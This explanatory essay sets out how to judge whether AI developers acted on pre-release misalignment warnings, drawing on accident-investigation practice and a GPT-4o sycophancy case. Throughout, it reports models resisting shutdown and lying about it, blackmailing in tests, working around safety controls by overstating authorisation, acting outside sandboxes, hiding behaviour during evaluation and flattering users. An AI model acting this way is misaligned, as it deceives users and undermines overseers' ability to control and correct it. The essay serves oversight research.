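# How to tell whether an AI developer acted on a pre-release warning

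## Pre-release warnings and the responses open to a developer

Companies that build large AI models test them before public release. Testers sometimes find that a model deceives its users, takes unauthorised actions, or acts differently when it recognises a test. A finding of this kind that reaches the developer before the model's public release is a pre-release warning. The underlying fault is called misalignment, which means that a model pursues ends, or uses means, that its developer or user did not intend. Between April 2025 and November 2026, three American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, received several such warnings and responded in quite different ways. Outsiders see little of what happens inside these companies, so they have to judge from dated, public evidence whether a company changed its product in response to a warning or only recorded it.

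### From training to release

Training a large model takes weeks or months, and engineers save copies, called snapshots or checkpoints, along the way. Later snapshots have had more training, some of it aimed at safety, so they can behave quite differently from earlier ones. The snapshot a tester examined may not be the one the developer releases. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reported that red teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) had several snapshots of GPT-4o, at different stages of training and safety work, for months before deployment.

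Staff usually get a new model before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, when engineers confine it to sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments); internal deployment, when the company tests its alignment and watches its behaviour closely; and external deployment. Internal deployment has its own dangers, since staff may give the model access to code and servers, and outside testers do not always finish before it begins. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company reported completing its outside evaluations of cyber-offence, situational awareness and scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own ends while it appears to comply) before broad internal deployment. Another reported completing its outside safety tests only afterwards.

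OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers several kinds of staff test: fixed sets of questions, monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Developers also use outside testers. Apollo Research, which specialises in scheming, ran the scheming tests on OpenAI's model o1, and METR, a non-profit, gave the model tasks in autonomous work and AI research. OpenAI has also worked with the British government's testing body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

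A weakness of all these tests is that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It may then behave well during the test and differently in ordinary use, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it seems. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models.

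Developers publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which test results require which safeguards or stop a release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that bring the risk down. Staff must also write down why they accept the remaining risk and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. These rules are firmest on dangerous capabilities. For loss of control, which includes deception and unauthorised action, OpenAI calls most of its risk tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially. When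 tests find that a model lies, the developer will therefore often have to rely on judgement rather than an agreed threshold.

The public learns about pre-release warnings and developers' responses mainly through the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, compares the model's alignment risk with that of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. Developers also revise cards after publication, so anyone who relies on a card needs to know which version they have. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, changing the stated alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document.

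### What makes a finding a warning

A pre-release warning concerns a model's behaviour, so a discovery that a model is good at something dangerous does not count as one. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for caution, one of which was preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. That is a finding about capability. If testers had found Astra hacking without permission, that would have been a finding about behaviour. The two kinds of finding often arrive together and prompt the same safeguards, which makes it harder to tell which one a developer was responding to.

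The finding must also come before public release, whether from formal tests or internal deployment, and it must reach people who can change the plan. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, describes a company in which only ten employees worry seriously about misalignment. They have perhaps 3% of the computing budget and little political capital, and colleagues will undo any safety measure that makes their own work harder. A finding that reaches only those ten has not yet warned the developer in any useful sense, but one that reaches the leadership counts as a warning even if they ignore it.

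### The responses

A developer that has received a warning can do any of the following, and usually does several at once.

- Withhold the snapshot: Anthropic did not release the early version of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had advised it not to deploy.
- Retrain: as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts, engineers trained a model to remember its instructions better over long tasks after it had taken unwanted actions.
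- Delay: in August 2026 OpenAI kept advanced training on pause while it worked on alignment, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.
- Restrict access: Anthropic offered one model in two forms, Fable 5 for everyone, with blocks on high-risk biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, with the relevant blocks lifted. (Capability prompted this, rather than misbehaviour.)
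- Add safeguards: OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole course of a model's actions and can pause the session.
- Publish the finding: in the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed rare cases in which the model worked around safety controls during internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.
- Call the test contrived: Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 4 that its attempts at self-preservation appeared in "extreme test scenarios" and were "rare, difficult to trigger", a mild form of this response.
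- Patch one scenario: a developer could train a model to behave well in the one test that caught it and leave neighbouring situations alone.

Calling a test contrived is sometimes fair. A commenter on the forum thread *Apollo Research did not find any instances of egregious misalignment* objected to an Anthropic test in which models blackmailed a fictional executive, because its instructions gave the model a single value-laden goal that ordinary users would not set. If the objection holds, the result is weaker evidence about ordinary use, but raising the objection does not change the model.

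Retraining and patching can look identical from outside, because in both cases the model now passes. The forum post *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* argues that if auditors have found only the easy problems and the developer has fixed those, nobody can claim that the system has passed an audit, since the auditors spent their time on simple faults and may have missed the hard ones. The post expresses surprise at finding no results from a fresh outside audit by Apollo Research of the version that Anthropic actually meant to release.

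### Heeded and absorbed warnings

A developer heeded a warning if it responded by changing the model, its safeguards, who could use it or when it was released, in a way that bears on the problem found. It absorbed the warning if it recorded the finding, published it or explained it away, but released the model as it would have without the warning.

To count as acting on a warning, a response must address the problem that the warning identified. New blocks on biology questions, however much work went into them, do nothing about a model that lies to its users. A delay may also be unrelated to the warning, since companies slow down for many reasons. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September 2026, while OpenAI was discussing a slower pace for the sake of safety, it also stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro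 plan because it was short of computing capacity. A product delayed that month could have been late for either reason.

By these definitions, a developer that publishes a finding may have either acted on the warning or absorbed it. Disclosure is useful to everyone outside the company, but if the developer only disclosed the finding, it absorbed the warning. Absorbing a warning is not necessarily blameworthy, since a company may investigate a finding, correctly conclude that it is trivial, and release on schedule. No one can observe the release that would have happened without the warning, so any verdict rests on indirect signs such as dates, changes to the product and repeated tests.

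### Would a developer release a model it knew to be misaligned?

How developers treat today's warnings is the closest thing to evidence on whether a company would shut down a model it caught trying to escape, that is, to copy itself out of the company's control or run itself inside the company without permission. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* calls this response the "catch-then-shut-down plan" and describes it as plausible that developers would adopt it. If they would, people worried about misalignment should put their effort into producing evidence of it. If developers would keep using the model anyway, better evidence would help much less, and the effort should go into outside rules or into safeguards that work on an untrusted model.

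In a 2024 post, *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*, Shlegeris argued that people would dispute the evidence and that it might not stop deployment. He reasoned similarly in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2025. He said that someone who already gave misalignment a 30% chance, as he did, would become nearly certain of it, which is only about a threefold change. Someone who had thought it very unlikely would probably treat the episode as an aberration ("AIs do weird stuff sometimes") and stay sceptical.

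A sceptic could see a model try to escape and still have grounds to doubt that it is misaligned. Suppose the sceptic initially puts the chance of misalignment at 1 in 1,000, and thinks an escape attempt is ten times as likely from a misaligned model as from one that is merely glitchy. After one attempt, the sceptic should put the chance of misalignment at about 1%. To reach even odds, they would have to think the attempt roughly a thousand times as likely from a misaligned model. People inside the company would therefore argue about how much likelier the attempt is from a misaligned model, and anyone with a product to ship has a motive to argue for a lower number.

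Rivals would also have an excuse to dismiss a competitor's warning. Shlegeris said that if he ran a company that wanted to race ahead, and a competitor reported an escape attempt, he would at least claim that the competitor might have rigged its model's training to produce one. Rigging would be easy, and proving that it had not happened would be close to impossible. Competition also affects companies that believe the evidence. *Ten people on the inside* describes even relatively reasonable developers as too rushed to err on the side of caution. Commenters found Shlegeris too hopeful, if anything. One replied that almost no useful safety measure avoids disrupting other people's work, so the ten employees he describes would achieve little.

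Public reactions to milder findings fit the first part of this prediction. Under the forum post *OpenAI's o1 tried to avoid being shut down and lied about it*, one commenter attributed the behaviour to a deliberately constructed situation and a large number of prompts, and another replied that the AI's actions are what matter. These comments are only weak evidence of what AI company executives would decide, though.

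The best factual reply is a case from 2026 in which OpenAI, by any reasonable reading, heeded a warning despite competition. A model built to work unaided for very long periods misbehaved during limited internal use, in ways that the existing tests had missed. It acted outside its sandbox, and once told the user that it was getting around a security control. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, retrained the model and added the monitor described above. Engineers then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access only after this check.

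It is less clear how far this case answers Shlegeris. The account is OpenAI's own and gives no figures for the replay, and the "low severity" group included an unsuccessful attempt to access other employees' computing resources for no good reason. Pausing a model with few users, all of them staff, is far less disruptive than withdrawing a product. The model was also pursuing its assigned task by means it had been denied, rather than scheming. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), praised both the pause and the disclosure but rejected monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer to a model that keeps trying to get round its restrictions.

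The suspicion of rigging is also somewhat weaker now. eWeek reported that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents in which their models reached real organisations during tests. A company that has seen this behaviour in its own models cannot easily call a rival's report a fabrication.

OpenAI has since made broader promises. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman*), and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. Altman had also talked to staff about a voluntary pause with rival companies, though Siddiqui noted that agreement might be hard to reach. These promises show that leaders take the risk seriously enough to talk about it. They are weaker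 evidence than the pause in internal use that OpenAI reported in July, because a developer gives up nothing by making a promise until a release date depends on it.

Another reply is that shutdown may be the wrong measure of whether a developer heeded a warning. Shlegeris himself makes most of this argument in Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*. He grants that a company that kept running a model it knew was scheming might still spend drastically more of its resources on the danger, and that each attempt it caught would help it catch the next. Even a responsible company might keep using the model if it needed it to reduce a greater risk from other AI systems. A developer can therefore heed a warning and still use the model, provided that its safeguards really changed.

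Shlegeris sets a strict minimum standard for a reasonable company. On first finding that a model in use is scheming, the company should tell the public, halt nearly all use of every model of similar or greater capability, and resume only if independent experts judge that deployment is the best way for the company to reduce risk. This applies even if the company believes it has fixed the problem. Shlegeris guesses that companies that deploy known schemers will not meet this standard. The standard did not strictly apply to OpenAI's model, which was not a schemer. By comparison, OpenAI described pausing the one model, restored access on its own judgement, and published its account several weeks after staff had begun using the model again.

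## Five questions for judging a response

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, has issued more than 15,800 safety recommendations since 1967. It cannot order anyone to follow them, but it tracks each reply and publishes a grade. The grades distinguish promised fixes from completed ones, and outsiders need to make the same distinction when an AI developer responds to a pre-release warning.

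### How accident investigators grade replies

The NTSB keeps a recommendation open while it still expects something from the recipient, and closes it once it does not. It can rate the reply acceptable or unacceptable in either case. Under the definitions in the NTSB's *Status Explanation*, a plan that would meet the recommendation is rated "Open—Acceptable Response", and the rating becomes "Closed—Acceptable Action" only when the work is complete. If a recipient disagrees and the Board sees no prospect of changing the recipient's mind, it closes the file as "Unacceptable Action". "Closed—Reconsidered" mostly covers recipients that reject a recommendation and persuade the Board that they are right, for instance because the proposed step would not work. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* gives 67 acceptable closures and 9 unacceptable ones for 2025.

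One recommendation took more than eleven years to close. On July 17, 1996, the centre fuel tank of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded shortly after take-off from New York, killing all 230 people on board. That December the NTSB made two recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines. In A-96-174, it asked for design changes that would keep explosive mixtures of fuel vapour and air out of tanks, such as filling the empty space with nitrogen. In A-96-175, it asked for measures in the meantime, such as topping up the centre tank with cooler fuel before a flight. In August 2000 the NTSB changed the status of both from "Open—Unacceptable Response" to "Open—Acceptable Response".

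The FAA never required the temporary measures. In November 2005 the Board closed A-96-175 as "Unacceptable Action" (NTSB, 2006), five years after grading the FAA's reply acceptable. On the design changes, the FAA first concentrated on removing anything that might make a spark inside a tank, although the Board had already concluded that this was not enough while the vapour could explode. In May 2006 the wing tank of a Boeing 727 exploded on the ground in Bangalore. AVweb's *Exploding Fuel Tanks* reported that it had the electrical shields meant to prevent sparks.

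The FAA finally issued a rule on fuel-tank vapour in July 2008. It limited flammability in new airliners with more than 30 seats and required changes to passenger aircraft built since 1992, according to the NTSB's *Explosive Mixtures in Fuel Tanks on Transport Category Aircraft*. In its annual report for that year, the NTSB counted the rule among the acceptable responses that allowed it to close recommendations.

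### Medical devices and the duty to check a repair

The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) applies an international standard, ISO 13485:2016, to companies that sell medical devices in the United States. Under that standard, a manufacturer that corrects a fault must review whether the correction was effective and check that it has not made the device less safe.

The FDA, the American regulator of food, drugs and devices, applies a similar rule to firms that have received a formal warning letter. It will not close the matter just because a firm says that it has acted or will act. According to the FDA's *Inspections, Compliance, Enforcement, and Criminal Investigations*, the agency must verify the corrections itself, usually by a follow-up inspection. In its letter *Carolina Liquid Chemistries Corp* (2020), the FDA closed a warning fifteen months after sending it, and some firms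 wait longer. In *Gojo Industries Inc* (2020), a letter to a maker of hand sanitiser, the FDA wrote that it could not verify all of the company's corrections. Gojo may have fixed everything, but the FDA did not assume that it had.

### How the Space Shuttle's damaged seals became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed that an organisation can review a warning many times, in good faith, and still come to accept the risk. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the Space Shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings. After the second Shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They studied the damage, concluded that the ring still had a margin of safety, and classed the risk as acceptable. After later flights they found more damage, some of it worse, and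 judged it against the damage they had already accepted.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found the same sequence repeatedly: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgement of the risk, a review of the evidence, an official decision to accept the risk, and a launch. In 1985 NASA responded to the seal problem with a formal launch constraint, which should have held up flights until engineers had dealt with it, but the manager of the booster project waived the constraint for each flight that followed. On January 28, 1986, after an unusually cold night, a joint failed and Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

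Vaughan argued that managers largely followed safety rules before the Challenger launch, and that under those rules they could accept a little more damage to the booster seals each time. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. If she is right, a developer's careful and honest review of a finding is no evidence that the developer acted on it.

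Something similar happened recently near Washington's Reagan National Airport. After an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter, a working group recommended moving or removing Route 4, a helicopter route. The FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. Data from October 2021 to December 2024 showed more than 15,200 close approaches between aircraft, Axios reported in *NTSB "urgently" recommends permanent helicopter traffic restrictions near DCA* (2025). Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told Congress that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the northern stretch of Route 4 exceeded the published altitude limit at some point (Homendy 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

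On January 29, 2025, a helicopter on that stretch hit an airliner, and 67 people died. Six weeks later, the FAA (2025) announced it was permanently closing the segment. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the failure to act on earlier recommendations as part of the probable cause.

### The questions

No equivalent board grades AI developers, who often release a model within weeks of a warning, whereas the fuel-tank rule took years. The five questions below adapt the older practices to those conditions. No regulator or standards body has adopted these questions.

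1. What changed, compared with the plan before the warning?
2. Would it have changed anyway?
3. Does the fix reach the cause, as shown by held-out tests (tests of the same kind of behaviour in situations that the developer did not use to train the fix)?
4. Did an outsider test the released version?
5. Could the result have stopped the release, under a threshold set in advance?

The first three questions follow from the definition of a heeded warning. The last two are about outside testing and a prior threshold. A developer could heed a warning without either, but the public would have much less reason to believe that it had.

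In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model on June 1. In early May, an outside tester gives the model a task it cannot finish and asks it to report on its work. In 30 of 100 runs, the model claims to have finished. The developer retrains the model and repeats the scenario, and it lies in 0 of 100 runs. The developer releases the model on June 15. When someone tries a new scenario, in which the model has lost a customer's file and must say so, it lies in 25 of 100 runs.

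### What changed, and whether it would have changed anyway

Outsiders need to know the developer's original plan to see what changed. A published release date is the best record of it. If there isn't one, they can look at when customers were due to get access, which snapshot the testers received, and what former staff say later. In the example, the plan is unusually clear, and the developer departed from it by training the model further and releasing it two weeks late.

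Whether the warning caused those changes is harder to establish, since the developer might have done both anyway. The useful quantity is a likelihood ratio:

P(response | warning heeded) / P(response | warning ignored)

The ratio is the chance of seeing this response from a developer that took the warning seriously, divided by the chance of seeing it from one that did not. A ratio of 1 means the response is no evidence either way. The table gives invented but plausible figures for four responses. Its last column shows how confident someone who started at 50% should be, after seeing each response, that the developer took the warning seriously.

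| Response | Chance if heeded | Chance if ignored | Ratio | Confidence that the developer heeded the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More safety training before release | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| A paragraph in the system card | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% |
| A two-week delay | 50% | 25% | 2 | 67% |
| Withdrawal of a snapshot already due for release, with the finding given as the reason | 30% | 3% | 10 | 91% |

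Most developers that heed a warning will not withdraw a model, so the top figure in the last row is only 30%. Withdrawal is still strong evidence that a developer heeded the warning, because one that ignored it would hardly ever withdraw a model. A paragraph in the system card is weak evidence, because nearly every developer that heeds a warning will write one, and so will most of those that do not.

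A missing response is also evidence. Suppose 70% of developers that heed a warning publish a retest, compared with 20% of those that ignore it. Then 30% of the first group and 80% of the second publish no retest, so finding none lowers your confidence that a developer heeded the warning from 50% to about 27%.

These percentages are guesses, and people will disagree about them. Someone who thinks developers slip by two weeks for ordinary reasons 10% of the time gets a ratio of 5 for the delay, while someone who puts that figure at 40% gets 1.25. But they now know what they disagree about, and the developer's record of missed dates could settle it. A more serious danger is counting the same evidence twice. Retraining takes time, so a developer that retrains will usually be late as well, and multiplying the ratios for retraining and delay would overstate the evidence that it acted on the warning.

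### Whether the fix reaches the cause

In the example, retraining certainly changed the model's behavior. If the model still lied 30% of the time in the original scenario, the chance of 100 honest runs in a row would be 0.7^100, or about 3 in 10 quadrillion.

The model may still lie there sometimes. If it lies in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that all 100 come out clean is (1 − p)^100. At p = 3% this is still about 5%, so by the usual statistical standard, 100 clean runs cannot rule out a true rate of about 3%. A shortcut called the rule of three says that after n clean runs, the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

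The 3% is an upper limit, and the true rate may well be much lower. The limit matters because so many people use these models. If 10,000 users a day put the model in that situation, a 3% rate would mean 300 lies a day. The upper limit for the Shuttle can be calculated in the same way. It had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last flight, and that record is compatible with a failure rate of about 12%.

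More runs of the original scenario would not have shown that the retrained model lies about a lost file. Testers need a new scenario to find that, and they need to run the old snapshot in it too. If the old snapshot lied in 30 of 100 runs and the retrained model in 25, the difference could easily be chance, since its margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. Retraining would then have taught the model to behave in the original scenario and perhaps nowhere else. If the old snapshot lied in 80 of 100 runs, retraining helped a good deal, but a model that lies to a quarter of the customers whose files it loses still has the original problem.

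Removing a known source of sparks from a fuel tank prevents the explosions that source would have caused, while removing the explosive vapour also protects against sources nobody has found. Repairs to an AI model differ in roughly the same way. Since nobody can usually inspect the cause of a model's problem directly, a held-out test is a way to check which kind of repair the developer has made.

A retrained model can pass held-out tests without having improved, because retraining on a recognisable test may increase its evaluation awareness, or ability to tell when it is being tested. Retraining can then make the model less safe, just as a correction can make a medical device less safe. The best protection is to draw some of the new scenarios from real use, so that they look as little like tests as possible, and to check whether the retrained model has become better at telling tests from real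 use. If it has, more clean runs provide little reassurance, because the rule of three applies only if the test resembles the situations in which people will use the model.

### Outside tests and thresholds

The NTSB, rather than the FAA, grades the FAA's replies. A developer that repeats a test on its own model and reports success is grading its own reply, and it has a release date to meet. An outside test is most valuable when the tester chooses the scenarios, tests the snapshot that will be released, and may publish the result without the developer's approval. In the example, the outside tester found the problem in May but never saw the June model, so the tester's name in the system card would be evidence only about the earlier model, which nobody can use.

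Developers can fairly reply that they know their models better than anyone, and that an outsider with a few days of limited access may miss what a good internal team would find. A thorough internal retest with published methods can be better evidence than a hurried external one. Where neither exists, the sensible verdict is the one the FDA reached on Gojo, that the repair may be real but nobody outside the company can tell.

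A test can stop a release only if somebody has the authority to act on a bad result and has decided beforehand what a bad result is. Suppose the developer in the example had written in April that it would not release a model unless held-out tests showed, at 95% confidence, that the model lied in fewer than 1% of runs. The 25 lies about the lost file would then have blocked the release. Even 100 runs without a lie would not have been enough to permit it, since the developer would have needed about 300. Without such a rule, the developer could decide after seeing the results that 25 lies were tolerable.

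A written threshold, like OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking, is better than none, as long as you read the version in force when the warning arrived. Developers revise their policies, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. They can also grant themselves exceptions. NASA's constraint on the O-rings was a threshold set in advance, but it stopped no launches because one manager could waive it every time. Some safety researchers distrust numerical thresholds for misalignment, with some reason. Nobody knows what rate of lying is safe, developers can train a model towards whatever the test measures, and a company may set the threshold too high for any model to reach.

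The developer in the example changed its model, probably because of the warning, but the change did not fix the cause. The verdict depends on whether the developer had seen the 25 lies before June 15. If it had and released the model anyway, it absorbed the warning. If the result came later, it tried to heed the warning and failed, and its response to the second finding will be more informative than its response to the first.

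### When a response fails to count

Withholding a snapshot is good evidence that the developer acted on the warning only if the snapshot was a real candidate for release and its replacement does better on the same kind of behaviour. Companies routinely replace early snapshots, so a developer that ignored the warning would also have withheld one it never intended to release.

Retraining doesn't count as acting on the warning if it covers only the test scenario that revealed the problem, or if it was already scheduled and the developer didn't change it. A developer can address the second concern by saying what new data or rewards it added after the warning, and when.

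A delay counts as acting on the warning if the developer used it to repair the model or to run a test that could have led to a different decision. If the developer releases the same model with the same safeguards two weeks later, having learned nothing in between, the risk is unchanged.

Restricting access to a model may not address the danger. Keeping it from the public makes sense if the danger is misuse by criminals, but if the danger is that the model exceeds its instructions, the trusted companies that keep access may be the customers most at risk, because they are the most likely to let it work unsupervised on their own servers. The developer's staff are in the same position. A restriction also loses much of its value if the developer lifts it on a fixed date without new evidence.

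Added safeguards also have to address the problem described in the warning. OpenAI ran the right kind of check when it replayed the situations in which its long-running model had gone wrong, but the evidence would have been stronger if OpenAI had reported how many bad actions the safeguards caught.

### Refuting a finding and dismissing it

Sometimes a developer should leave a model unchanged because the finding was wrong. Suppose that in the May test, faulty software showed the model a message that its work had been saved when it had not. The model repeated this in good faith, and the tester scored it as a lie. The developer repairs the software, keeps every temptation to lie, and runs 300 trials across several scenarios, in which the model makes no false reports. The developer shows the tester what went wrong, and the tester withdraws the finding. Releasing the model unchanged on June 1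 would be reasonable. The developer has refuted the finding, and in the NTSB's terms the file would close as "Reconsidered".

A developer dismisses a finding when it raises an objection without testing it. The usual objection is that the scenario was artificial. That may be true, but if artificiality caused the model to lie, the model should lie less in a realistic scenario. A developer with a large stock of real conversations can build such a scenario and check, and if it doesn't, it has only given a reason to doubt the finding.

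A developer can refute a finding only with a test that could have confirmed it. To check this, the developer can train a copy of the model to lie and run the new test on that copy. If the test does not catch the copy, a clean result for the real model is weak evidence that it is honest. The Shuttle's successful flights would have failed this standard because nobody had designed them to find out when a seal would fail. They showed only that damaged seals had survived the conditions of those launches.

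It also matters who accepts the refutation. The Board assigns "Reconsidered" only if it agrees with the recipient's reasoning, and "Unacceptable Response" if the recipient argues without convincing it. No one in AI has the Board's role, so the nearest substitute is the tester who raised the warning. Testers can be stubborn about their own findings, so if the tester will not agree, the developer can publish both tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

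Many findings will turn out to be partly right. For example, a better test might show that a model lies in 2% of runs instead of 30%. The original figure was then too high, but the model still lies, so a smaller response, such as warning customers and monitoring for lying, could be proportionate.

### The case for publishing

A developer gets almost no credit under these questions for publishing a warning, but there is still a good case for publishing, because it lets other people act when the developer does not. A bank that reads about the false reports can require a person to check the model's work. A rival can run the same scenario on its own model. Researchers can build the held-out test that the developer never ran, and legislators can ask the developer why it never ran one.

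The Washington collision shows both the power and the limits of publishing recommendations. The NTSB could not compel the FAA to act, but it published 50 recommendations after its investigation, and Congress took up many of them. By July 2026, in her *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026), Homendy could credit Congress with "significant, historic steps". She also complained that many serious gaps were no closer to being fixed, and that Congress had left for its summer recess without passing a final bill. Before the crash, the data on close encounters had done no good because the FAA had not regularly reviewed it. The NTSB has now recommended that the FAA create a public database of such encounters.

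For an AI warning to be useful to others, the developer has to publish the scenario, the number of runs, the rate of bad behaviour and the model snapshot tested. Customers can't plan around a statement that the model "occasionally" misreports its work. A system card published on release day also comes too late for anyone to object before the release. Disclosing the warning earlier to government testers and other developers would avoid this, though the developer would give up some commercial secrecy.

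Publishing an ugly finding also exposes a company to criticism it could have avoided by staying silent. If every published fault brings only blame, companies will look less hard for faults or describe them more vaguely. Critics can reduce this risk by giving credit for the disclosure and focusing their criticism on what the company did next.

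## GPT-4o, April 2025: testers' doubts overruled, then a withdrawal

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Some of the company's expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Within days, users were complaining that the chatbot praised terrible ideas and told them they were geniuses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

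Researchers call this fault sycophancy, meaning that a model tells users what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. OpenAI acknowledged in its second and fuller post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, so the behaviour was misalignment in the sense that the developer had not intended it.

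### How the update passed review

By then OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. Engineers often test many small changes separately, then combine them into one model. OpenAI runs offline evaluations (fixed sets of questions) and safety tests on that model, and experienced model designers try it themselves in what staff call "vibe checks". Finally, the company runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users.

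The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination (making up facts) and deception, but mainly to track progress. It had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the review.

For their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that one candidate version, which staff called HH, stood out in the A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then ran its vibe check. A member of the team said that HH had felt off: it was too eager to keep the conversation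 going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

In OpenAI's milder account, hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never made it into the formal test results. The Times relied partly on anonymous staff, and OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, so neither account deserves complete trust. They agree on the important point that the doubts reached the people making the decision. OpenAI described the choice as whether to withhold the update on subjective impressions alone, when the offline evaluations and user trials looked good. It chose to launch, beginning the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finishing the next day.

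### The reaction and the rollback

Sam Altman announced that the update had improved GPT-4o's intelligence and personality, but users disagreed almost at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. The chatbot supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

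Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, because this was the quickest way to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found that post "relatively thin", but he was delighted with the longer one of May 2, which reminded him of a good post-mortem on a service outage.

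### How a thumbs-up can teach flattery

The longer post-mortem explains what probably went wrong in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Engineers choose the signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe or popular with users, and decide how much each one counts.

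The April update added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to favor responses that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

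An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user proposes a bad business plan. The primary signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the user-approval signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.58. The flattering answer wins once the primary signal's weight drops below 4/7, or about 57%.

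Now suppose engineers make three improvements, each of which takes 8 percentage points from the primary signal. Any one of them leaves the signal at 72%, and training still clearly favours frankness, but all three together leave it at 56%, and training begins to favour flattery. If the engineers tested each improvement separately, they would find nothing wrong. OpenAI did report that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

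### Whether "felt off" was a warning

OpenAI's decision has a reasonable defence. Testers have reservations about many models that turn out to be harmless, and developers can't work out what to fix from a comment that a model "felt off". A company that stopped for every such comment would release very little.

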